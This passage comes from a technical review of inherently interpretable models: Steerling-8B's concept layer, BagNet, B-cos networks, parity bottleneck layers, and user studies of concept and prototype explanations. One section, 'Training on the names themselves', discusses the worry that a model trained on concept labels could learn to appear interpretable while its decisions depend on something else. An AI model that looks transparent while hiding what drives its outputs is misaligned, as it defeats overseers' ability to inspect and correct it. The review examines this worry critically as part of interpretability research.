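| Residual | (0.2, 0.5) | 0.9 | (2, −1.3) | 2.7 |
| Total | (3, 1) | 7.0 | (3, 1) | 7.0 |

The arithmetic is exact in both cases, but either split explains something only if "sports" becomes active for text about sport and its embedding has a sensible effect on the output.

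Editing a concept changes the score only if the software keeps the residual fixed. Setting "sports" to zero in the trained split lowers the score from 7 to 3.4. If the software then recalculated the residual, the residual would include the missing 3.6 and the score would return to 7. So an edit adds a multiple of one embedding to $h$. Anyone can do this to any language model with any vector, but in Steerling-8B training has tied the vector to a name.

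*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier version without a residual, in which the output layer received only $\hat k + \hat u$. That sum can differ from $h$, so the concepts (labelled and unlabelled together) were a real bottleneck.

The released model keeps the residual when it generates text. Madsen and colleagues compared smaller models with and without the residual, and kept it because the version without it was noticeably less capable. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmark tasks. Both findings can be true, because a model trained with a residual may retain what it learned from it after the residual is removed, and the "several" tasks may not include those where removal reduces performance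 most.

### What training has to supply

If the three parts always added up to $h$ during training as well, the model would predict text equally well whatever the concept activations were, so training on text prediction alone would not lead it to use the concepts. Madsen and colleagues therefore disturb the sum by applying dropout to the residual, randomly setting some of it to zero during training. The dropout rate was 10% in the main stage of training and 30% in a shorter second stage. Dropout worsens predictions that depend on the residual, so training favors putting the information into the concepts.

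Three losses shape the concepts directly. The concept loss penalises differences between the combined activations and the chunk labels. The reconstruction loss trains the unlabelled part to equal $h - \hat k^{\text{GT}}$, where $\hat k^{\text{GT}}$ is the labelled part computed from the labels instead of the model's own activations. The independence loss penalises linear correlation between the labelled and unlabelled parts, to discourage the unlabelled concepts from repeating information from the labelled ones.

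The reconstruction loss shrinks the residual by moving its contents into the unlabelled concepts, so a small residual doesn't show that the labelled concepts explain much. The unlabelled concepts can absorb only part of $h$, because $h$ has 4,096 entries and all 101,196 unlabelled embeddings are mixtures of 256 learned directions. The rest of $h$ has to pass through the labelled concepts or the residual.

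Training the model to predict text can also push extra information into the labelled activations, the leakage that affects other concept bottlenecks. Madsen and colleagues try to limit it with teacher forcing, which replaces $\hat k$ with $\hat k^{\text{GT}}$ at randomly chosen steps. At those steps, the output layer learns from the labels, and extra information in $\hat k$ can't improve the predictions. Koh and colleagues' independent training is similar but makes the substitution throughout. In Steerling-8B, the substitution happens at every step at first, then at half the steps, and no longer at all by the end of the second stage, because labels aren't available when people use the model. Training then continues without this protection, and none of the four interpretability measures that Guide Labs tracks shows how much leakage remains.

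### How much of a prediction goes through named concepts

The most prominent of these measures is the share of a prediction that comes from concepts. With $L$, $U$ and $R$ for the labelled, unlabelled and residual terms of a token's score, it is

$$\frac{|L| + |U|}{|L| + |U| + |R|}.$$

The average over predictions on text held out from training was 0.876 for the base model and 0.893 after further training to follow instructions. In the "goal" example, the value is 0.87 with the trained embedding and 0.61 with the arbitrary one.

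The measure combines labelled and unlabelled concepts, and the published figures for the finished model don't separate them. A model could score 0.876 even if its labelled concepts contributed nothing, and the reconstruction loss trains the unlabelled ones to capture whatever the labelled ones miss. The score shows that the residual is fairly small, but not how much the labelled concepts contribute. Guide Labs could easily publish that share, since the calculation already includes the labelled term.

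Adding absolute values can also mislead. If the labelled part added 5 to a score, the unlabelled part subtracted 5 and the residual added 1.4, the measure would be 0.88, even though the residual supplied the entire net score. The penalty on correlation between the two concept parts should make such cases rare.

Mistral Small also rated how well a concept's name and description matched the tokens whose scores the concept's embedding raised most. The average was 3.77 out of 5, where 4 means that most of the tokens fit and 3 means that a significant number are off topic. The average had already reached 3.73 before any training rewarded such matches directly, so the match seems to be a by-product of learning the labels and predicting text together. But the same model tagged the chunks and named the concepts, so its ratings may be too high.

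The rating also covers only a concept's effect on the output. A concept called "election law" could promote "ballot" and "recount" and still become active in passages about something else. Guide Labs does report a measure of activation, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting the concepts in held-out text.

The AUC is more informative than the concept loss of 0.002 in the technical report, which is low mainly because nearly every concept is absent from any given chunk. In one held-out sample, the labelling software assigned about eight of the 33,732 concepts to each chunk. A model that gave every concept a probability of about 8 in 33,732 for every chunk would have a loss of about 0.0023. As with the birds, though, the AUC doesn't show what evidence the model uses. A unit for one drug interaction might respond to any text about prescriptions and still rank most chunks correctly.

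### Benchmarks beside ordinary models

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a summary of the technical report, compares the base model with open models of about the same size, most of them from 2023 and 2024. The scores are averages over seven benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics.

| Model | Training compute, relative to Steerling-8B | Average score |
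|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 |

Guide Labs says Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of these models on average and higher than those with comparable compute budgets. LLaDA, which like Steerling-8B generates text by filling in blanks, is an exception to the second claim. It used about the same compute as LLaMA2 and DeepSeek and scored ten points higher than Steerling-8B. Most of its lead comes from mathematics and general knowledge, where scores depend heavily on the training data, so the gap may have little to do with the concept layer.

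Madsen and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training smaller models both with and without the layer. They found a small gap in how well the two versions predicted text, and the gap didn't grow with scale. Since the three parts add up to $h$, the layer doesn't block any information when the finished model is in use, so any loss in performance must come from the layer's effect on training.

All four measures of interpretability improved as Madsen and colleagues used more compute. This is encouraging, because larger networks might have bypassed the concepts more. However, the share of a prediction that comes from concepts can also rise because unlabelled concepts absorb more of the residual.

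### A guarantee for particular questions

Madsen and colleagues define inherent interpretability as a "targeted guarantee" for particular questions, such as how much a concept contributed to a token's score, and say that it doesn't extend to every neuron. Guide Labs likewise describes Steerling-8B as "not a fully transparent model".

Their definition has five conditions. Three concern cause and effect:

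- The concept must be part of the computation that produces the output.
- The explanation must predict the effect of an edit to within a stated tolerance.
- The edit must be of a kind that training prepared the model for.

The other two concern meaning. Each concept's description must be accurate. The explained parts must account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the residual must be reported.

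Under this definition, leakage is a failure of meaning. In Madsen and colleagues' example, a unit named "sports" also encodes information about gender. Editing the unit still changes the score by exactly the amount the explanation gives, so the explanation is causally correct, but "sports" is an incomplete description of the unit. Separating cause from meaning in this way is fair, and it implies that exact arithmetic is no evidence that the names are accurate.

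The definition counts unlabelled concepts towards the explained share of a prediction, even though they have no description to check until someone names them after training. Those names would be guesses about what a unit responds to, like the names of a sparse autoencoder's units. Without a separate figure for named concepts, nobody outside Guide Labs can tell whether the share those concepts explain is closer to 80% or 8%.

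Steerling-8B is also meant to show which training passages an output resembles. According to the February announcement, outputs could be traced to the training data that "drove the output", but Madsen and colleagues claim only that the passages are similar to the output, not that they influenced it. They add that comparisons using the model's own representations automatically reflect its view. However, the index of training passages holds representations from a different, smaller model, and a separate network with about 15 million parameters translates between the two models' representations.

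### Steering with a concept

Explanations would be more useful if people could act on them by turning a concept up or down. The formula for a concept's contribution predicts exactly how changing its activation alters each token's score. Madsen and colleagues' main steering method instead adds the concept's embedding to the hidden state in earlier layers of the transformer. The formula can't predict the result, because the added vector then passes through the remaining layers, which nobody can read.

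Steering worked poorly after the main stage of training. For 72 random concepts, a language model scored the resulting text from 0 to 2 on how strongly the concept appeared and how well the text read. Concepts appeared more strongly with steering than when the prompt described them (1.07 against 0.91), but the text read much worse (0.97 against 1.59). About a third of the concepts, mostly less common ones, never became active, however strongly the researchers pushed them.

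Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the model's training, which had not included such additions. In the second stage, they therefore added embeddings at tokens that express a concept and rewarded the model for activating the concept and favouring words typical of it. In a matched comparison, this raised the text-quality score from 0.99 to 1.14 and the concept score from 1.21 to 1.24.

Embeddings also have effects that their names don't suggest. When the researchers tried to suppress "academic and commercial publishing" by subtracting its effect from the token scores, unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. The software now lowers the scores of tokens that the concept promotes and leaves other scores unchanged.

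### A test on medical triage

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (March 2026) tested whether editing concepts could correct consequential mistakes. They gave Steerling-8B 400 patient messages and case descriptions and asked whether each contained a hazard that needed action. Physicians had judged that 144 did. Software counted a hazard as detected if the reply contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "urgent care".

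Without any edits, the model flagged 51 of the 144 hazards (35%) and 78 of the 256 harmless cases (30%), so it could barely tell the two apart. This is unsurprising, because the February release was a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions.

The main test used 132 hazards written by a physician. The model had found 47 of them and missed 85. For each case, the researchers used other cases to choose the 20 concepts whose activations differed most between found and missed hazards. They then replaced these activations with fixed values. The table shows three of the edits.

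| Edit | Missed hazards fixed (of 85) | Correct detections broken (of 47) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 | 25 |
| Hazard concepts set to high values from correct detections | 19 | 24 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 | 29 |

Setting hazard concepts to zero worked no better than setting random concepts to zero (p = 0.84). Basu and colleagues conclude that the edits disrupted the model generally instead of correcting it. Because 99.92% of concept activations were below 0.01, they also infer that the concepts contribute very little to the model's computation.

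The second inference is doubtful. With 33,732 concepts, the remaining 0.08% is still about 27 concepts per case, and a message about an allergic reaction shouldn't activate many more than that. A small activation can also have a large effect if its embedding is large. Basu and colleagues didn't measure how much the labelled concepts added to the token scores, so their finding can't supply what is missing from Guide Labs' figures. The finding would be compatible with a concept share of 0.876 if most of that share came from unlabelled concepts.

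The random edits set 20 randomly chosen concepts to zero, which should change almost nothing because the average activation across all concepts was 0.000126. Yet 55 of the 132 answers flipped. The most likely cause is chance in how the model generates text. Basu and colleagues let the software choose words partly at random for their baseline answers, and they mention turning this off only for two methods that they tried on another model. If chance alone can flip 40% of the answers, a modest benefit from editing the hazard concepts would be hard to see. The study gives no sign that those edits helped, but it isn't strong evidence that they did harm.

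Basu and colleagues also describe the 33,732 concepts as medical, but the library is general and only about 8% of its concepts concern medicine. It is unclear whether the model they tested had received steering training, which Guide Labs first described in June. The February release had trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, the same total as the version with steering training, but its announcement doesn't mention steering training. That training would in any case have prepared the model for vectors added in earlier layers, whereas Basu and colleagues replaced activations in the concept layer.

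The researchers had more success with Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model. A simple classifier on its hidden states separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982, although the model identified only 45% of the hazards in its written answers. Adding a vector that separated detected hazards from missed ones corrected 19 of 79 misses but broke 4 of 65 correct detections. The two models and the two kinds of edit are too different for a direct comparison, but a vector found after training did at least as well here as built-in concepts.

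### Training on the names themselves

*Steerling-8B*, a short forum post about the release, compares the concept loss to the "Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the output of the method meant to inspect it. This raises the more general worry that a model trained this way could learn to look interpretable while the concepts it displays have no effect on its decisions.

The labelled concepts are terms in the sum that produces each score, so the worry doesn't fit the design exactly. Changing one of them while holding the rest fixed changes the output. But its effect might be small compared with that of the unlabelled concepts, or its activation might track the subject of a passage while the decision depends on something else in $h$. Training on labels would produce accurate labels in both cases, so their accuracy is weak evidence that the model uses the concepts as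 a reader would expect.

Shani (2026), in *From Found to Designed*, supports building concepts into language models but points out that doing so doesn't settle whether the model represents those concepts or has only learned features that correlate with the training objective. As one test, Shani suggests checking whether the same representations reappear when the model is retrained from a different random seed.

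Madsen and colleagues argue that explanations from different training runs share a common basis, because the list of concepts is fixed in advance. But this guarantees only that every run has a unit called "sports", and the units in two runs might respond to different things. Checking this by repeating the full training would take a lot of computing, since the main stage alone occupied 320 processors for about 21 days. Guide Labs has already trained much smaller models with the same 33,732 concepts, though, and repeating a few of those runs would take far less.

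## Restricting the backbone itself

Steerling-8B puts its concept layer on top of an ordinary transformer, so most of its computation is as hard to read as that of any other language model. Other designs restrict the backbone itself. BagNet limits each feature to a small patch of the image. B-cos networks change the arithmetic in every layer so that, for any one image, the whole network amounts to a weighted sum of the pixels. Parity bottleneck layers make parts of a transformer work from a short list of active features.

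### Fingers as evidence for a fish

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built BagNet by shrinking most of the 3 × 3 windows in a ResNet-50 to 1 × 1. This limits the last layer's receptive field to a square patch 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version. For each patch, BagNet computes 2,048 features, and a linear layer turns them into a score for every ImageNet class. BagNet then averages each class's scores over all the patches, regardless of their positions, and predicts the class with the highest average.

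The version that uses patches 33 pixels wide, each covering about 2% of a typical input image, included the true class in its top five for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. The version with patches 17 pixels wide did so for 80.5%. The widely used network VGG-16 reaches 90.1%, and the best models before deep learning that also ignored the arrangement of local features reached about 75%.

One ImageNet class is the tench, a large fish. Brendel and Bethge found that BagNet often recognises it by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people in the photographs tend to hold the fish up like a trophy. Suppose that a photograph has only three patches, with these invented scores:

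| Patch | Score for "tench" | Score for "goldfish" |
|---|---|---|
| Fingers | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Green background | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Scales | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Average | 3.4 | 1.6 |

BagNet predicts "tench", and would do so with the patches in any order. Replacing the fingers with a patch of water that scores 0 for both classes would lower the average for "tench" to 1.4 and change the prediction to "goldfish". A reader can work this out from the table because changing one patch doesn't affect the scores of the others, as long as they don't overlap. The same property makes BagNet easy to fool. Brendel and Bethge point out that five loose wheels would give it more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle.

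The table doesn't explain why fingers score 6.0. A deep network computes that score from the 3,267 colour values in the patch, and nobody can read the network. It might be responding to skin colour or to the green between the fingers, even though someone looking at the patch would probably guess that the fingers matter. Brendel and Bethge don't claim otherwise, since they define interpretability for their purposes as how evidence from small patches combines into a decision. As with ProtoPNet's similarity scores, two patches can both score 6.0 for "tench" and have nothing visible in common.

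Still, knowing exactly where the evidence is rules out many wrong explanations. Carmichael and colleagues restricted receptive fields for the same reason in their pixel-grounded prototypes, and Saralajew and colleagues used patches 33 pixels wide to show that a model was using birds' heads to score their wings. The restriction also makes BagNet slower than ResNet-50, at about 155 images a second compared with 570, because BagNet shrinks the image less from layer to layer.

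BagNet's maps may also help explain ordinary networks, because BagNet and ResNet-50 seem to rely on many of the same parts of a photograph. When Brendel and Bethge covered the 100 small squares that the 17-pixel BagNet ranked highest in each image, ResNet-50's average probability for its leading class fell to 0.263. When they chose the squares with DeepLIFT, which had full access to ResNet-50, the probability fell only to 0.379.

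### The B-cos transform

An ordinary unit in a neural network computes a weighted sum of its inputs. The sum can be large because the weights match the pattern in the input or simply because the weights are large. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, remove the second possibility by replacing the sum with

$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \hat w^{\top} x \cdot |\cos(x, \hat w)|^{B-1}.$$

Here $\hat w$ is the weight vector scaled to length 1. The cosine measures how closely the input and weights align, from 0 when they are at right angles to 1 when they point in the same direction. The exponent $B$ is usually 2. The output cannot exceed the length of $x$, and reaches it only when the input and weights are perfectly aligned.

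For example, the input (3, 4) has length 5. A unit whose weights are (0.6, 0.8) matches the input's direction exactly and outputs 5. For a unit with weights (1, 0), the weighted sum is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. An ordinary unit could make up for the poor match with larger weights, such as (10, 0), but here the weights are scaled to length 1. Training rewards high scores for the correct class, so it pushes the weights towards patterns that recur in images of that class.

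The output of 1.8 is also what an ordinary weighted sum would give with the weights (0.6, 0), since 0.6 × 3 + 0 × 4 = 1.8. In the same way, every layer multiplies its input by a matrix that depends on that input. Multiplying the matrices of all $L$ layers gives a single one for the whole network:

$$y = W(x)\,x, \qquad W(x) = \tilde W_L(a_L) \cdots \tilde W_2(a_2)\,\tilde W_1(x),$$

where $a_l$ is the input to layer $l$. Each class score is then a sum of contributions from the pixels. Convolutional B-cos networks leave out the constants, called biases, that most networks add in each layer, because a constant belongs to no pixel and would be missing from the sum. Vision transformers still add a code for each patch's position, so for them the sum over pixels isn't quite complete.

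*B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) compares B-cos networks with standard ones on ImageNet. The table shows how often each network's top prediction was right.

| Network | B-cos accuracy | Difference from standard, in points |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | −0.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 76.6% | −1.7 |
| ResNet-50, longer training | 79.5% | −1.4 |
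| ConvNeXt-Tiny, longer training | 77.5% | −5.0 |
| Vision transformer, tiny | 60.0% | −10.3 |
| Vision transformer, large | 75.1% | −0.7 |

Most networks lose little accuracy, but the smallest transformers and the ConvNeXts lose a lot. Böhle and colleagues expect the ConvNeXts to improve with tuning, because other researchers had optimised the training recipe for standard ConvNeXts. The original B-cos networks also took up to 60% longer to train and run.

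### Exact sums and what they leave out

An exact sum over pixels is less of an achievement than it sounds, because any function can be written as one. For a network with output $f(x)$, the choice

$$W(x) = \frac{f(x)\,x^{\top}}{\lVert x \rVert^2}$$

makes $W(x)\,x$ equal to $f(x)$ for every nonzero image. The contributions add up perfectly but depend only on how bright each pixel is. Böhle and colleagues themselves point out that ordinary ReLU networks also have an accurate linear summary for each input, which people usually can't interpret. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the design to networks that process graphs, likewise rests its case on alignment and not on exactness alone.

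The best evidence for alignment comes from a test with nine photographs of different classes arranged in a 3 × 3 grid. For each class, Böhle and colleagues measured how much of the positive contribution fell on the right photograph. An even spread would put 11% there. The B-cos ResNet-50 put 90.2% there, while Integrated Gradients, the saliency method that Margeloiu and colleagues used on birds, scored 57.5% on the same network and 26.9% on a standard ResNet-50. The networks classified these photographs correctly and with high confidence, so harder images might give lower scores. The test shows that the sums locate the right object, but it doesn't show which of the object's properties mattered.

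The weights also apply to only one image. *SIC* (2025), which presents an image classifier built with B-cos layers, states that $W(x)$ varies from input to input and is fixed only while one input is being explained. This matters when predicting how the output would change if the image were different. In the example above, the unit with weights (1, 0) gave 1.8 for the input (3, 4), and the second entry contributed nothing. But setting that entry to zero raises the output to 3, because (3, 0) points in the same direction as the weights. Changing a pixel that contributes nothing can therefore have a large effect in a B-cos network, whereas setting a unit to zero in a head with fixed weights removes exactly its contribution.

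So the sum shows how one score divides among the pixels, but not how the network arrived at the weights. B-cos networks store each colour with its opposite so that black pixels can contribute. For a 224 × 224 photograph, the row of $W(x)$ for one class therefore has 301,056 weights. The network uses every layer to compute a new set of weights for each photograph.

Even a correct sum can be hard to understand. Böhle and colleagues found that some of their networks used the edges of the image to raise the scores of all classes, then used the object to lower the scores of the wrong ones. The explanations accurately highlighted the edges of every photograph, but viewers learned little about the object from them. The researchers fixed this by changing the training targets so that the network no longer gained from strongly negative scores for the wrong classes.

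*B-cos LM* (2025) converts trained language models into B-cos networks by changing their layers and then fine-tuning them on the task, which takes much less compute than training B-cos networks from scratch.

### Tracing a wheel to its curves

Every unit inside a B-cos network is also a sum over pixels, so the same algebra can show which pixels a concept score comes from. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used this to trace concepts back through the backbone.

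They froze a trained B-cos network and inserted a sparse autoencoder at one or more of its layers. At each position in the image, the autoencoder rewrites the features as a list of 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, usually with only 16 or 32 active. The rest of the network receives only the features rebuilt from these concepts. Unlike Steerling-8B, it has no residual to carry what the concepts miss. The autoencoder also has no biases, which keeps the sums exact.

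This makes it possible to divide a class score among concepts, a concept's activation among pixels, and a late concept's activation among earlier ones. In the main example, a photograph of a school bus, an early concept for yellow contributes 4.3% of the "school bus" score, and an early concept for curves contributes 2.9% of the activation of a later concept for wheels.

Restricting the network in this way lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than 3 percentage points. On bird images, the loss was under 1 point when the autoencoder was placed in the later layers. Processing 50,000 images took 108 to 112 seconds, compared with 104 for the unrestricted network.

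Parchami-Araghi and colleagues then tested whether concepts with large contributions matter to the prediction. They deleted concepts one at a time, starting with the largest contribution, and the class score fell faster than when they ranked concepts by other common measures. This is reassuring because the two-number example shows that a concept's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. In early layers, though, accuracy collapsed after the researchers deleted just a few concepts. These concepts were active in every image, and the researchers suspect that they encode average features. If so, part of every explanation at those layers depends on units that carry almost no information about the particular photograph. When the researchers left these concepts in place, the contributions still gave the best ranking.

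In a user study, 38 volunteers rated how interpretable each concept was from the ten images that activated it most. They rated FaCT's concepts much higher than the original network's features. Adding maps of the pixel contributions raised the ratings of early concepts by about half a point on a scale of 1 to 5, and one concept for upward curves gained 2.5 points. Part of this analysis covered only concepts that had scored 2.5 or less without the maps. Scores selected for being low tend to rise on a second measurement anyway, so some of the increase may not be due to the maps.

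The concepts get their names only after training. When the researchers used CLIP to name some of them automatically, it labeled a concept that looked like limbs "flexible" and one that looked like a person in a shirt "rugby". The trace doesn't depend on these names, but readers rely on them to understand it.

Curves supplied 2.9% of the wheel's activation, and other early concepts supplied the remaining 97.1%. These shares hold for only one photograph, because the layers between "curve" and "wheel" compute new weights for each image, so the trace doesn't give a general rule for recognising wheels. It still shows how a backbone builds a unit more directly than a concept bottleneck or a prototype does. The same algebra would apply to a unit trained on human labels, such as "yellow wing", if all the layers below it were B-cos layers without biases. A reader could then see how much of the unit's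 score came from the bird's wing and how much from its head.

### Parity bottleneck layers

A transformer alternates between attention, which moves information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP, which processes each token separately. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) put a bottleneck in front of every MLP. Their larger model has 1.3 billion parameters and 24 bottlenecks, whereas Steerling-8B has a single concept layer.

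In the larger model, the state for each token is a list of 2,048 numbers. The bottleneck first picks the 16 entries with the largest absolute values. It then picks the best 32 of 32,768 further directions, scoring only those that a fixed scheme links to one of the 16. The MLP receives the sum of these 48 directions, each multiplied by its score, with the total rescaled to the norm of the original state.

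Learning the directions during training and storing them for every layer would increase the model from 1.3 to 4.5 billion parameters. A parity bottleneck instead computes each direction from the binary digits of the feature's number. Each entry of the direction depends on a particular selection of those digits, and is positive if the selection contains an even number of ones and negative if it contains an odd number.

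In an example where directions have only four entries, the entries select the first and third binary digits, the first alone, the second and third, and the first and second. Feature 5 is 101 in binary, so the selected digits contain 2, 1, 1 and 1 ones, which gives the signs (+, −, −, −). Feature 6 is 110, which gives (−, −, −, +). These two directions are at right angles, so changing one feature's score doesn't affect the other's. In the real model, Mack and colleagues prove that the overlap between any two directions is at most about 0.04, where 1 means they are identical.

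The directions therefore have no meaning before training. Mack and colleagues hypothesize that almost any large set of nearly independent directions will acquire interpretable meanings if the network has to use only a few at a time. People have to work out the meanings afterwards, as with an autoencoder. Positive and negative scores on the same direction usually stand for unrelated things, so the researchers count them as two features. An earlier design called codebook features used a learned list for a similar purpose, but Gao and colleagues note that its results come from relatively small language models.

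The main drawback is slower training. The larger model needed 20 billion tokens to predict text about as well as an ordinary model of the same size did after 3 billion, and each token took 22% longer to process. Training therefore takes about 8 times as long, and about 14 times as long for a smaller model with about 200 million parameters.

Mack and colleagues say their models match or beat ordinary ones on every benchmark, but this isn't true of the version they used for most of the interpretability tests, which they trained with two extra losses. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, that version scored 26.4%, compared with 29.3% for the ordinary model and 31.1% for the parity model without the extra losses. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing a sensible continuation, it scored slightly higher than the ordinary model (37.6% against 37.0%).

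### Better control, weaker descriptions

Mack and colleagues compared their parity features with the features of sparse autoencoders trained on an ordinary model. Small groups of parity features were better at detecting known properties of the text. They also showed less absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific one activates instead. But they did worse on automatic interpretability, which tests how well a language model can describe what a feature responds to, and that is a serious weakness for someone who wants to read the model.

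Another test counted how many features the researchers had to edit to change a prediction, such as the pronoun after "The nurse said that". Parity features needed fewer edits than autoencoder features on all three tasks. The comparison somewhat favours the parity model, though, because a single edit could replace one of its features with another. The same replacement took two edits in an autoencoder, where each edit could only change the value of one feature. One of the tasks also had only 17 to 23 usable pairs of prompts per run.

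The steering results are weak for both models. For 100 concepts such as religion and war, a language model scored how far steering had moved the text towards the concept, from 0 to 2. The best average was about 0.23 for the parity model and about 0.18 for the ordinary model with an autoencoder. The judge's instructions describe 0.5 as "very subtle hints". The parity model's text stayed more fluent than the ordinary model's as steering grew stronger, though. The researchers steered the parity model at every layer and the ordinary model at only one, because those methods worked best for each.

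The strongest argument for the design is that an MLP can't act on a feature missing from its list of 48. A post-hoc autoencoder doesn't guarantee this, and Mack and colleagues cite evidence that autoencoders can produce plausible features even from a transformer with random weights. However, the exact scores of the 48 features could carry extra information, as concept scores do. The MLP is also an ordinary network, so knowing all its inputs doesn't reveal how it used them.

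Attention has no bottleneck. It reads the full state, which bypasses every MLP on its way to the output, so information missing from the lists can still affect the prediction. Mack and colleagues also tried putting bottlenecks before attention, and the model predicted text about as well but became harder to interpret. They suggest that leaving attention unrestricted may explain why their advantage in the editing tests was smallest on a task about people's names, which transformers solve mainly with attention.

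## What people can do with the readable part

A readable head may help the model's users even if the backbone stays opaque. A radiologist could check a "bone spur" score against the X-ray, correct it to get a more accurate grade, or learn enough about the model to anticipate its failures on new patients. In studies, people can check concepts fairly well when the concepts are few and easy to see. Evidence that their corrections improve decisions is mixed, and hardly anyone has tested whether readable heads help people anticipate failures.

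### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 950 crowd workers, 50 per study. They compared explanations from BagNet, ProtoPNet, ProtoTree (a decision tree whose branches test for prototypes) and GradCAM, a post-hoc method that draws a heat map for an ordinary network.

In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and picked the class they thought was correct. Kim and colleagues hid the class names so people had to rely on the explanations. The table shows the results for birds. The last row covers only photographs the model classified correctly, and guessing would give 25%.

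| | GradCAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions believed | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Wrong predictions believed | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Correct class picked out of four | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions, whichever explanation they saw. ProtoPNet had the largest gap between the first two rows, about 20 points, so its explanations helped people somewhat in spotting errors. But in the distinction task, people did better with heat maps for an opaque network than with any of the readable designs. When the model had misclassified the photograph, people found the correct class only 26.4% of the time with GradCAM and 32.0% with BagNet. Kim and colleagues do not report this figure for the two prototype models.

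Participants also had to say which class BagNet had predicted. They only had to find the heat map with the most evidence, but they were right just 50.4% of the time. People can't easily do BagNet's simple sum by eye.

Participants also rated how similar each prototype was to the matching part of the image. For ProtoTree, their ratings had almost no correlation with the model's scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, the rank correlation was −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other. Kim and colleagues treat negative values as agreement here, probably because the model's best match has rank 1, but neither value was statistically significant. They conclude that the model's measure of similarity differs from people's. However, the reported p-values (0.49 and 0.12) match a correlation over ten points, presumably the ten prototypes in an explanation. A test that small could easily miss real agreement.

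### A redesigned test

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) objects to several features of HIVE. Participants had to give fine-grained ratings, which are unreliable when people disagree about what each option means. The study marked prototypes with rectangles that can cover much more than the matching region. It also hid the similarity scores and grouped the prototypes by class, although ProtoPNet uses the scores and compares an image with all its prototypes.

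Davoodi and colleagues designed new tests rather than repeating HIVE, using photographs of birds, cars, and cats and dogs. Crowd workers saw two pairs of image patches, each made up of a prototype and its match in a new image, and chose the pair that was more alike, or both, or neither. They accepted only 40.4% of ProtoPNet's matches as similar, and only 43.0% for the best of the seven methods. This is stronger evidence than HIVE's correlations that the model's measure of similarity differs from people's judgments.

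Workers did much better in another test, where they saw the ten prototypes most similar to an image, each with its relative similarity and class number. They guessed which class ProtoPNet had predicted and were right 96.0% of the time. But they could get the answer without looking at the pictures, by seeing which class number came up most often and with the highest similarities. Davoodi and colleagues also left out images for which those ten prototypes weren't enough to reproduce the model's prediction. So people can follow ProtoPNet's head when they see its numbers, even if most of the matches look wrong to them. With ProtoPool, where several species share a prototype, they were right only 48.8% of the time.

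### When people make the corrections

The intervention curves for concept bottleneck models usually come from software that replaces predicted concepts with stored labels. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* studied 705 people making their own decisions. Some classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". Others classified sparrows as one of two species, using visible features such as a striped chest. Each person classified ten items, of which the model classified eight correctly. The table shows how often people's final answers were right.

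| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and six editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Showing the concepts, or letting people edit them, didn't significantly improve on showing the label alone in either task. Some of the most impressive results lack this comparison. Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, found that a prototype model raised the accuracy of eight medical professionals reading brain recordings from 47% to 71%. But they compared the model's help with no help, and the display included the predicted probability of each class, so the improvement might have been just as large without the prototypes.

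The sparrow study shows that people can check concepts. They changed 33% of the concepts the model got wrong and only 5% of those it got right. For the emails, where people may reasonably disagree about what counts as time pressure, they changed 22% and 9%. The researchers made checking easier than usual by choosing bird photographs that showed all six features.

About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Excluding them raised that group's accuracy on sparrows to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the label alone. People were also right on 88% of the sparrows for which they edited a concept and 79% of the others. People who edit may be more careful, but the researchers doubt that this explains everything, because excluding people who never edited made no difference for emails.

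Participants who edited concepts were less inclined to say that the system could do the task better than a novice, even though it did do better on these items. The model was right 80% of the time, and unaided participants were right 73% to 76% of the time.

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had twelve doctors and trainees with knowledge of dermatology each diagnose ten skin images with a model that used 22 concepts. Seven participants made a total of 93 changes to the concept values. These changes generally maintained or improved the accuracy of the values, but only 14 altered the model's diagnosis. Accuracy was 78.6% for participants who made changes and 78.0% for those who didn't.

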